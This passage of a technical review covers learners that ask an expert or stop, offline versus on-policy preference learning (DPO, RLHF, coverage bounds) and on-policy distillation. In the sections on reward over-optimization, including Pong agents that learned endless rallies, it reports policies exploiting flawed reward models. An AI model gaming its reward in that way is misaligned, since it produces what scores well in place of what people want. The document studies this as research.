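Trinh and colleagues then trained two programs in the changed game to decide when to ask. The one given the screen image asked at 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the player's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1% of steps) than when it wasn't (13.4%). The researchers conclude that the player's network probably didn't represent the coin. If so, no rule based on that network's uncertainty could detect that the coin had moved.

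Random questions help with this problem because they don't depend on the learner's confidence. The algorithm by Plaut, Zhu and Russell also asks some questions at random. But random questions offer little protection against a single fatal step, because a learner that asks at a random 5% of steps has a 95% chance of taking that step without asking.

In a broader comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert in 19 simulated environments. The learner could not practice with the expert beforehand, and the test tasks differed from the training tasks. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a rule trained directly on the test tasks with the expert present.

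### Stopping instead of asking

If there is nobody to ask, the learner can stop. *Learning When to Stop* studies this option, called selective imitation, for a learner whose environment has changed since training. For example, a car trained on dry roads might pull over in a blizzard. The learner has ordinary demonstrations from the old environment, but only recordings of the states the expert visited in the new one, such as dashcam footage without steering commands.

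The algorithm, SeqRejectron, finds the policies that match every recorded action. It chooses one to act and a few others as validators, then stops as soon as any validator would take a different next action. It uses the footage to choose validators that make it stop in time, whichever of the remaining policies is the expert's. For any such policy, 20 validators are enough to keep late stops to at most 5% of the recorded episodes on average, regardless of episode length.

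The paper assumes a deterministic expert in the policy class and n recordings from each environment. It proves that the learner rarely stops in the old environment and that, in the new one, it loses little compared with the expert before it stops. The probability of stopping in the old environment and the loss in the new one both shrink roughly in proportion to √(log|Π|/n). But the guarantee on the loss doesn't count the unfinished part of the task, and after a large change the learner may stop in nearly every episode. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' imitator, it gets no answers that could settle the disagreement, so it will stop in the same place next time.

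The experiments let an expert finish the task after the learner stopped. These handovers closed 99.8% of the gap between the learner and the expert in Pendulum, with a pendulum 40% heavier than in training, and 51% in BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot whose motors had lost 60% of their torque. The learner handed over control in only about 2% of episodes in the original environments.

When a shove at the start of the episode unbalanced the walker, stopping didn't help, because the later states looked like those in training. In one version of the game Freeway, the expert had taken the same action in every training state. Policies trained only to copy the expert never disagreed, so the learner never stopped.

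### Experts who are slow, wrong or unavailable

The theorems on asking assume that the expert answers before anything else happens. A robot arm can usually wait for an answer. In the study of three robots, each robot was idle for an average of 26 of 350 steps under ThriftyDAgger. A car traveling at 30 meters per second covers 60 meters if the driver takes two seconds to respond, so it has to ask early enough to leave time for the answer. In one Space Invaders test in *Learning When to Stop*, handing over late was worse than never handing over.

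The expert may also be wrong. In both theories of asking, the expert is the standard for the learner, so the learner may become as dangerous as the expert. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest not using AI for a high-stakes task unless some mentor is almost always safe. They also assume that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same situation. If a tired mentor gives one wrong answer, their algorithm stores it and may treat the same action as familiar in similar situations. They cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the learner can eventually act optimally with an imperfect mentor. This mentor must never take an unsafe action and must sometimes take the best one, and the proof covers only a finite number of states.

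Without a mentor, the learner needs some other warning. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it could learn from bad but survivable experiences, as people become more careful about food after food poisoning, though their current model doesn't include such experiences. The learner could stop instead, but only when stopping is safe. A car can often pull over, but a surgical robot may not be able to stop halfway through an operation without harming the patient.

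## Preference data collected once or collected as the model changes

Language models also learn from people's choices between two responses, but these choices give no direct information about responses that were never generated. Training changes what the model writes, so developers can either keep using the old choices or collect new ones on the current model's responses.

### Three responses, one comparison

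Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, but the dataset compares only A with B, and labelers preferred A two-thirds of the time. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when A is twice as likely as B, and two very different policies satisfy this condition.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
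|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Near | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Far | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 2.10 |

The loss depends only on the ratio between A and B, so it doesn't favor the near policy over the far one, even though the far policy is useless if C is gibberish.

Samples from the two policies show the difference. The far policy almost always produces C, 9.7 times as often as the reference policy does. RLHF measures its KL penalty on such samples, so it can penalize this shift even if nobody has judged C. But someone has to judge C to find out whether it is a good response.

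### What the data have to cover

Coverage is the extent to which the data include the responses that a policy would produce. One measure of it is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability in the data. In the example, this ratio is infinite for any policy that ever produces C.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use this ratio to separate DPO from RLHF. Global coverage puts a limit, C_glo, on the ratio for every possible policy, including one that always gives the same obscure response. Partial coverage needs a limit, C_KL, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. Song and colleagues assume that the data come from the reference policy and that each method learns rewards with a mean squared error of ε on those data. For DPO, these are the rewards that its probabilities imply. Counting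 the KL penalty as part of the score, they prove losses on the order of

C_glo · √ε for DPO and C_KL · √ε for RLHF.

C_KL is never larger than C_glo and can be much smaller. If ε = 0.0001, C_glo = 1,000 and C_KL = 10, the bounds are 10 points for DPO and 0.1 points for RLHF.

They also prove that DPO needs global coverage. Their counterexample has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy never produces C. DPO may make only a small error on the data, learning probabilities for A and B that are each 1% too low. But the missing probability has to go to C, which makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite. Real language models give every response some probability, so the divergence stays finite, but it can still be very large.

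The guarantee for RLHF also assumes that the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, which keeps the trained policy's KL divergence to at most 2R′/β. Without such a limit, a reward model that gave C a very high score would lead RLHF to favor C as well. If B scores 0, A scores 0.69 and no response can score more than 1, the best policy for RLHF at β = 1 produces C at most 17% of the time. Song and colleagues justify treating the methods differently by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalize reward scores, whereas DPO has no natural limit on the rewards it implies. C_KL can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence, so the guarantee may be weak even when the scores are bounded.

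RLHF collects no new judgments in this theorem, so its advantage over DPO comes from the limited scores and the KL penalty on its own samples.

The ratio can also overestimate how much data a learner needs, because data about one response may be informative about another. If reward depends only on length and B is halfway in length between A and C, comparisons of A with B also determine the relative value of C. Song and colleagues give a similar example in which the best response is missing from the data. DPO correctly raises its probability while lowering the probabilities of the two responses that labelers compared.

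Their method, HyPO (hybrid preference optimization), adds the missing penalty to DPO. It trains on the recorded pairs and measures the KL divergence on unlabeled samples from the current policy. The team tested it on summarizing Reddit posts, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the judge. HyPO's win rate was 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 instead of 69. PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, still did better. In a chat experiment with Llama 3, HyPO did better than DPO on two benchmarks. On one of them, MT-Bench, HyPO only matched the original model (8.09 compared with 8.10), while DPO made the model worse (7.75).

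### Coverage that improves from round to round

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed in their analysis. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study how it changes when developers keep collecting judgments. In each round of on-policy DPO, the current policy generates n new pairs of responses, a judge picks one response from each pair, and the next policy is trained on those choices.

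The first batch gives only a rough estimate of the target policy, the one RLHF would reach with the true rewards. But it moves the learner closer to that policy, so the second batch contains more informative responses and gives a more precise estimate. Kim and colleagues measure coverage by how much the sampled responses vary in the features that distinguish good responses from bad ones. C₀ is the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within a distance R of the target, and the learner is assumed to start within that distance. If the batch size n is at least on the order of C₀, every round reduces the error by a constant factor until the batch size limits the precision. With smaller batches, the first update may not improve coverage, and the guarantee no longer applies.

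To get within a distance ε of the target, the two approaches need a total number of judgments on the order of

C₀/ε² for offline learning, and the larger of R²/ε² and C₀ · log(R/ε) for on-policy DPO.

With C₀ = 10,000, R = 8 and ε = 0.1, offline learning needs a million judgments and on-policy learning about 44,000, ignoring constants and some other factors. In the worst case, any method whose pairs all come from the initial policy needs at least the offline number. Both approaches need about C₀ judgments before they can learn much, so new rounds save labels only after that. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting larger batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

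The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a policy class with fixed features that contains the target, and a judge that follows the true preferences. If the judge is another AI model with different preferences, the learner converges to that model's preferences instead.

In their experiments, reward models acted as the judges. On the Reddit task, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO trained for five passes on the first round's pairs began to get worse after the first pass. In a chat test with Llama 3, on-policy DPO's length-adjusted win rate rose from 39.8% after one round to 45.4% after three, compared with 41.3% for three passes over fixed data. But on-policy DPO received new pairs in every round, so part of its advantage may come from having more labeled data. A fairer comparison would give the offline learner the same number of pairs, all from the initial policy.

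### Early evidence for fresh labels

Researchers noticed the value of fresh labels long before they had this theory. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games by having people compare clips of one to two seconds. In one ablation, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, and the programs did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues explain that the programs' behavior kept changing, so a reward model trained on early clips captured only part of the true reward.

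The ablation used 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. A program picked the winner of each comparison using the task's true reward, so inconsistent human judgments can't explain the failure.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested repeated collection with human labelers. They had crowdworkers compare responses from their best current policies, added these comparisons to the old data, trained a new reward model and then trained new policies. The later models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading.

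They therefore ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter models. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses, mostly from early models. The other learned from the same number, split equally among the early data, responses that a reward model had selected as the best of several, and responses from RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. This is better evidence than a comparison in which one model also gets more labels. But only about a third of the second dataset came from RLHF policies, so the test doesn't show how much those responses contributed on their own.

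The new comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of the early comparisons but only 67% of those between responses from RLHF policies. As a model improves, its responses become more alike in quality, and each judgment may give less information about which is better.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

Fresh labels mainly correct reward over-optimization, in which the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly. The score keeps rising during training, but the quality people would perceive levels off or falls.

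It would take a great many human judgments to measure this directly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores count as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimized policies against those and compared the two scores. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold score in reinforcement learning follows

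R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model's size and data. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level when d is e times larger. A policy that has moved 7.4 times as far in KL divergence as the best one has therefore lost its whole improvement. A KL penalty raised the smaller reward model's score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. In that experiment, developers could have done as well by stopping training earlier.

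Bai and colleagues saw signs of the same problem with human data. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized a policy against one of them. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimization in DPO too, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. The formula above fitted the results of DPO-type methods well, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgments.

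Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to this kind of law. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their law explained 97% to 99% of the variation and held across model sizes and noise levels.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly. Training then finds the best approximation for the responses in the data, which may be a poor one for the responses the policy writes later. Even unlimited comparisons of early responses don't remove this error, but new comparisons from the current policy address it because they change which responses the reward model has to fit.

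The question annotators are asked also matters. For part of their data, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the *more* harmful of two responses. These comparisons showed the model what to avoid but gave it little guidance on how to respond very well to a harmful request. Many early policies answered even slightly sensitive questions by urging the user to seek therapy or professional help. More comparisons of the same kind would probably not have fixed this, and Bai and colleagues planned to ask for the best response instead.

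### What better offline methods can do

New judgments are expensive, so some researchers have tried to make better use of old ones. Ackermann and colleagues give more weight to comparisons of responses that the current policy is likely to produce. If each response in a pair is three times as likely under the current policy as under the original one, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 3 = 9. They retrain the reward model with the new weights several times during training. This outperformed standard RLHF and DPO in summarization and chat experiments without new labels. But as the policy moves further from the original, a few pairs receive most of the weight and the estimates become unreliable. In the three-response example, no pair contains C, so there are no comparisons involving C to reweight.

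Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, attribute some of DPO's failures to its loss function. They prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO-type losses can't improve a policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference policy is already ideal. Their alternative, EXPO, is also offline and achieved higher win rates than the DPO variants they tested. DPO's failures therefore don't always mean that a learner needs new data.

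Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, rely on pessimism, which means assuming that a response is bad unless the data give good reason to think otherwise. They consider the KL penalty too weak for this. If a policy produces a response half the time and the reference policy produces it once in a thousand times, the KL divergence is about 2.8 nats. If the reference policy produces it only once in a million times, the divergence is about 6.2 nats. The data contain a thousand times less information about the rarer response, but the penalty is only slightly more than twice as large. The chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio π/π_ref instead of its logarithm, grows about a thousandfold.

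Their method, χPO, adds this penalty to DPO by replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref for a response. With n preference pairs, χPO's loss compared with any chosen policy π* is on the order of

√( C* · log|Π| / n ),

where C* is the average of π*/π_ref over the responses of π*. A further factor grows exponentially with the range of the true rewards. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, while χPO's depends only on the policy it has to match. Developers therefore don't need data on every strange response a model could produce, though they do have to tune the strength of the penalty.

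The new formula does not solve the three-response example by itself, because the loss still depends only on A and B. The theorem also limits how much the implied rewards of any two responses can differ. With a limit of 2 points and β = 1, a policy that fits the comparisons perfectly can give C a probability of up to about 35% under DPO's formula and 18% under χPO's.

When Huang and colleagues compared the methods on the Reddit task with a one-billion-parameter model, pessimism mainly protected against overtraining. After one pass over the data with standard settings, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. With four passes and a tenth of the usual penalty strength, χPO won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%.

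Pessimism can't supply information missing from the data. In another example from the paper, the reference policy gives a decent response, worth half a point, 50% of the time. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), and one is worth a full point and the other nothing. With n pairs, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and then no offline method can identify the good one. χPO stays close to the decent response, while DPO may put most of its probability on the worthless one. Pessimism prevents a large loss here, but it also gives up the extra half point.

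The guarantee also depends on preferences being consistent. If people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of the best policy is no longer enough. In the worst case, every offline method then falls short by a fixed amount, no matter how many comparisons it has.

### When to explore on purpose

A learner that can request judgments could quickly find out which of the two rare responses is better. It is given that one has a reward of 1 and the other 0, so under the Bradley–Terry model each comparison between them has a 73% chance of favoring the better one. The majority of 11 comparisons would be right about 95% of the time. But the learner has to propose these two responses deliberately, because if n is 10,000, sampling from the reference policy produces each of them on average only once in 20,000 responses.

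Ordinary on-policy training relies on the policy's randomness to produce new responses. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) calls this sampling passive and inefficient, and discusses methods that add a bonus for exploration. These methods are optimistic, meaning they try responses that might be excellent, because a judgment can correct the model if the responses turn out to be bad. The same optimism would be dangerous for an offline learner, which gets no such correction.

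The analysis by Kim and colleagues indicates that exploration helps when the initial policy almost never produces the responses that matter. Their second algorithm takes half its pairs from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen to vary the features of the responses as widely as possible. It needs only two rounds and on the order of dR²/ε² judgments, where d is the number of features. With d = 10 and the same R and ε as before, that is about 64,000 judgments, whatever the initial coverage. Plain on-policy DPO needs about 44,000 when C₀ is 10,000, but 4.4 million when C₀ is a million. The two bounds omit constants and measure error slightly differently, so only the gap at the larger C₀ is big enough to be meaningful.

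The fixed distribution is hard to use with language models because the algorithm has to calculate it separately for every possible prompt. RLHF makes a model's responses less varied, so Bai and colleagues used the simpler remedy of collecting comparisons from several versions of the model at once.

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people to compare the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

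## Why on-policy training can help without new labels

Training a model on its own outputs often helps even when people don't label them. RLHF with a fixed reward model uses no more information about human preferences than DPO, but it usually produces a better policy.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of training on four public preference datasets, with a large preference model in place of human judges. The offline policies trained on the recorded pairs, while the online policies trained on their own samples, labeled by a smaller preference model that had learned from the same pairs. At a given KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons. They also reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the team tried many more settings for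 the offline policies.

### Why the two methods should agree

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the two methods lead to the same policy. Any policy π can serve as a scoring rule, in which the score of a response is the logarithm of its probability:

r_π(x, y) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}).

The key premise is that the reward model can represent all the scoring rules that come from policies in the learner's class, and no others. The theorem also assumes exact optimization. In its simplest version there is no reference policy, and reinforcement learning maximizes the expected score plus the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. The proof then takes three steps:

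1. Reward modeling and direct training minimize the same Bradley–Terry loss over the same set of scoring rules, so both arrive at the same rule, log π̂.
2. The policy that maximizes expected score plus entropy gives each response a probability proportional to e^r.
3. Since r is log π̂, e^r is π̂. Reinforcement learning returns the policy that direct training had already found.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and labelers prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons. Direct training gives A a probability of 75%. A reward model scores A higher than B by log 3, or about 1.1 points. Reinforcement learning turns this difference back into odds of 3 to 1, which again gives A a probability of 75%.

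A second theorem adds the reference policy and shows that RLHF returns the same policy as DPO. It also assumes realizability, meaning that the learner's policy class contains the policies that would be best if any policy were allowed. Neither theorem depends on how many comparisons there are or which responses they cover.

A third result concerns SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer human demonstrations to its own samples. In a linear version of SPIN, the samples have no effect on the average update, which is the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This is because the model's probabilities always add up to 1, so lowering the log-probability of each response in proportion to how often the model produces it changes nothing on average. The result holds for any policy class.

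The premise about matching classes is close to practice, because developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number.

### A comparison with the same data and optimizer

Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the gap disappeared when they matched the two methods as closely as possible. They trained open Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. After supervised fine-tuning, they used about 93,000 human comparisons to train both a DPO policy and a reward model from the same checkpoint.

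For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the fine-tuned model and ranked them with the reward model. The best and worst summaries for each prompt became a new preference pair. They then trained with DPO on these pairs, using the same settings and number of updates as the offline version. They repeated the training with three random seeds and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries.

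Online DPO still performed better, and in a further test with different amounts of preference data, its win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher at every amount. Training the finished DPO policy for another round on its own samples also helped more than a second pass over the recorded pairs. GPT-4o's preferences can't fully explain this, because the extra round also improved the objective that both methods are supposed to optimize.

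The "online" data here were strictly on-policy only at the beginning, because the team sampled all the summaries once from the starting policy to save computation. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on continually sampling from the updated model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reviews several earlier studies that got much stronger results than standard DPO by building new pairs with the updated model in each round.

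### Whether the order of the samples matters

Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves after testing the idea with data from an online run. They saved every pair the run had generated, with its label, as an offline dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. They then shuffled the pairs, which kept the content but separated each pair from the stage of training that had produced it. On most of the datasets, the shuffled pairs did little better than the ordinary recorded pairs, though on Chat Arena they came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm.

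Training on better responses didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues built an offline dataset from the finished online policies' responses, but the offline learner trained on it improved only slightly on its starting point. Responses close to what the starting policy would write were more useful.

Swamy and colleagues object that this conclusion lacks a mechanism. A model trained on the old preferences supplies all the labels, and in principle one could calculate the best policy for a reward model without sampling. But that calculation is infeasible for long texts, and the data processing inequality doesn't cover how well a limited training run uses its data. In the shuffling test, two runs with identical pairs and labels produced policies of different quality. The training process must therefore matter as well as the information, even if nobody has explained exactly how.

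How much the order of the data matters also depends on the training method. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned on the winner of each pair, training on shuffled data worked about as well as training online.

### Regularization, optimization and broader data

Another explanation, also found in coverage theory, is that DPO does a poor job of keeping the policy close to the reference policy. Xu, Fu and colleagues found evidence for this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They took a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions and trained it on safety preferences. After DPO, only 55.4% of its responses were safe. Fine-tuning the model on safe responses from the preference dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Four rounds of DPO on the model's own responses, labeled by a learned reward model, raised it to 99.9%. PPO reached 99.5% and produced much more helpful responses.

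Some of the paper's most striking results don't explain why on-policy training can help without new labels. On a programming competition dataset, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems and DPO solved none, but PPO's reward came from running each new program against test cases, which gave it fresh feedback that DPO did not receive. PPO also needed careful tuning. On the introductory problems of another programming benchmark, its first configuration reduced the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, while the final one raised it to 44.4%.

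Swamy and colleagues accept that regularization contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap, for three reasons. Adding the missing KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, closes only part of the gap. SimPO, an offline method with no explicit penalty for leaving the reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. In their own comparison, the online and offline versions used the same regularizer. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the online version applied the same formula to the model's own samples, where drift is easier to detect.

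Perhaps extra samples make the optimization easier, even if they contain no new information. Filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it quicker to solve, even if the original squares already determined the answer. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding the prompts from the supervised fine-tuning dataset to the online training set, which nearly tripled its size. The win rate barely changed, which counts against the idea, but the first set of samples may already have provided most of the computational benefit.

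Swamy and colleagues found evidence against another explanation, that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The original comparisons came from many different policies, so they replaced these with a narrower set in which the fine-tuned model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose the winner. Training the DPO policy on its own samples still improved it.

But in the same test, online DPO starting from the fine-tuned model now did only about as well as offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because both versions learned from the same model's samples and only the labels differed. The result suggests that much of the original gap came from whose responses the policy trained on, as Tang and colleagues would expect.

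### Better scores for unfamiliar responses

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that the value of on-policy samples depends on how often the reference policy already writes the best responses. In one task, the reward favored the shortest possible responses, which the reference policy rarely wrote. PPO did better when it trained on fresher samples, even though its reward model had learned from a fixed dataset. In another task, the reward favored responses of average length, which the reference policy often wrote, and fresher samples made no significant difference.

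For this to explain the gap, the reward model has to score unfamiliar responses better than a DPO policy would. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found such a difference between ordinary reward models and the scores that DPO policies imply. Swamy and colleagues wanted to know why it arises when both models start from the same checkpoint and learn from the same data. They compared three ways of scoring a summary:

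- a single score for the whole summary, as in an ordinary reward model
- the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens
- DPO's score, which compares that sum with the one from the reference policy.

The single score was the most accurate on held-out comparisons from the original source, and DPO's score was the least accurate. Swamy and colleagues then had each model choose the best of N new summaries, and as N grew, the quality of the choices fell into the same order. The single score was therefore better on both familiar and unfamiliar responses, and its advantage on familiar ones still needs an explanation.

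### When checking is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that on-policy training helps because judging a response can be easier than writing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one, a policy has to pick the right turn at every junction. This difference in difficulty is called the generation–verification gap.

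The same difference appears in the mathematics of text generation. If r scores complete responses, the best policy under the entropy objective chooses token a after the text s with probability proportional to

Σ_y e^{r(x, y)},

where the sum covers every complete response y that begins with s followed by a. A rule for scoring summaries may be simple, but the probability of the first token depends on the scores of all the summaries that could follow. DPO has to learn these token probabilities directly from the comparisons. Learning a value function instead, which helped Viano and colleagues' control programs, wouldn't avoid the problem, because the logarithm of this sum is itself the value function.

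The equivalence theorem still poses a difficulty. If reward models and policies can represent the same scoring rules, there are equally many candidates for each, so neither should need more data than the other. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that neural networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the networks are large enough to represent complicated ones.

On this account, reward modeling finds a simple scoring rule that fits the preferences, and reinforcement learning then computes the best policy under that rule. RLHF in effect searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies. Another theorem shows that direct training would match RLHF if it could search the same smaller set, as long as the learner can represent the resulting policies and their scores are also simple. The only obvious way to impose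 that restriction, however, is to train a reward model first. The on-policy samples are then used to compute the policy, and the advantage comes from how easily the reward model can be learned.

### Attempts to refute the explanation

If checking summaries is easier than writing them, a small reward model should be enough. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good at choosing the best of several summaries as reward models the same size as the policy. Much larger ones were not discernibly better.

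They then changed the task so that checking an output would no longer be easier than producing one, which should remove the advantage of online training. In the first version, the model wrote two-word summaries, which need so little planning that writing a good one should be about as easy as recognizing one. Online training improved the DPO policy's win rate by at most about one percentage point.

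The second version replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary follows the wording of a human-written reference. To compute this score from the post alone, a program has to work out the reference, which it could then output as its own summary. Online training did not raise the score. A second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

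Both results fit the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. Two-word summaries give the policy less room to drift from its data, so coverage would also matter less. A reward model that isn't given the reference probably can't learn to predict ROUGE-L well, so online training would fail under any explanation that relies on an accurate reward model.

The test with different amounts of data was also inconclusive. With unlimited comparisons, DPO should learn the best policy and the gap should vanish, but the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points up to the full dataset. Swamy and colleagues suggest that learning to write good summaries directly would take far more data than they had.

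The least certain premise is the preference for simple functions. Swamy and colleagues cite several lines of research that support it for neural networks in general, but they didn't measure the complexity of their own reward models and policies. They suggest doing so by studying the networks' internal circuits. Their main evidence comes from a single summarization dataset and one family of fairly small models. They expect a larger gap in tasks that require longer planning, such as extended conversations and agent work, but didn't test this.

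### Challenges from 2025 and 2026

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute one step of the argument. They prove that a DPO-type model can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to write them. Its score depends on how much more likely a response is than under the original model, rather than on how likely it is now. At β = 1, scoring correct answers three points above incorrect ones requires raising their probability at most about 20-fold. A model that originally wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts would still almost never write one after that increase.

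A test of this used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. A DPO-type model with a billion parameters identified the correct route in 99.3% of new comparisons, slightly more than the 98.0% of an ordinary reward model, but it couldn't produce any correct routes itself.

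Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of DPO's scores to their dependence on exact wording. Making one word more likely at some point in a text makes its synonyms less likely there. In one test, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the others disagreed. Ordinary reward models and DPO-type models both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, ordinary reward models remained perfect, but the accuracy of DPO-type models fell to about 2%. After training on general chat, however, DPO-type models did as well as ordinary reward models or better on mathematics and code.

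This weakens part of the evidence for the generation–verification explanation, because DPO's less accurate scores may have nothing to do with the difficulty of writing. It doesn't show which method trains a model to write better. The model in the route experiment was very good at judging but very bad at writing, and Tang and colleagues found a milder version of the same difference. Their offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the recorded pairs correctly and their online policies ranked fewer than half correctly, but the online policies wrote better responses.

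Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, examine what happens when the model classes don't contain the right answer. With unlimited data and exact optimization, they get the following results:

| | The reward model can represent the true reward | It can't |
|---|---|---|
| The policy class contains the best policy | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good and sometimes better |
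| It doesn't | RLHF is at least as good and sometimes better | Either can win, but they tie if the two classes match |

In the lower left case, which is closest to the one Swamy and colleagues consider, DPO may not match RLHF even with fresh, correct preferences on its own samples. In small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, RLHF did better than DPO when the team restricted the policy, and worse when they restricted the reward model. A simple reward model therefore helps only if it can still represent what people want.

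Shi and colleagues also give a mathematical example in which the reward is easier to learn than the policy, even when the reward and policy classes both contain the right answer. Responses have two tokens, and only k of the first token's d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, reward learning that uses this sparsity can reduce the mean squared error to the order of k · log(d)/n. DPO's error stays on the order of d/n because the policy also has to account for the tokens that could come next, which involves all d features. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the reward model needs about 14 times fewer comparisons than DPO for the same error, ignoring constants.

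That result requires searching over every set of k features. A faster method has a guarantee of only √(k · log(d)/n). The lower bound for DPO applies once n is around d², or a million comparisons in the example. At that point the faster method's guarantee is about 0.008, compared with 0.001 for DPO. The theorem therefore proves that the reward can be easier to learn, but not that ordinary training benefits from this.

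Larger models may reduce the gap. Tang and colleagues found that it narrowed slowly as they increased the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. *Aletheia* (2026), which trains models to check code, compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on the model's own samples. GRPO's lead fell from 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 at 14 billion. But GRPO's rewards came from answers with known correctness, so part of its lead may come from new feedback.

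Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, offer a different explanation based on how people misperceive probabilities. They argue that on-policy samples better match people's impression of what a model is likely to produce, and that the clipping of large updates in PPO and GRPO imitates a human bias. When they built these distortions into training on offline data, they matched the results of online methods and trained up to six times faster. If this holds more widely, developers could get the benefit of on-policy training by changing how they use recorded responses.

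## Asking a teacher model about the student's own outputs

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response, and a teacher model, usually a larger one, calculates the probability that it would have written each token itself. This is DAgger for language models, with labels that are much easier to get. A human expert has to label states one by one, while a teacher model can process a finished 1,000-token response in a single pass and return its probabilities at every position. Developers usually discard the response after one update and have the updated student write new ones, whereas DAgger keeps all its earlier data.

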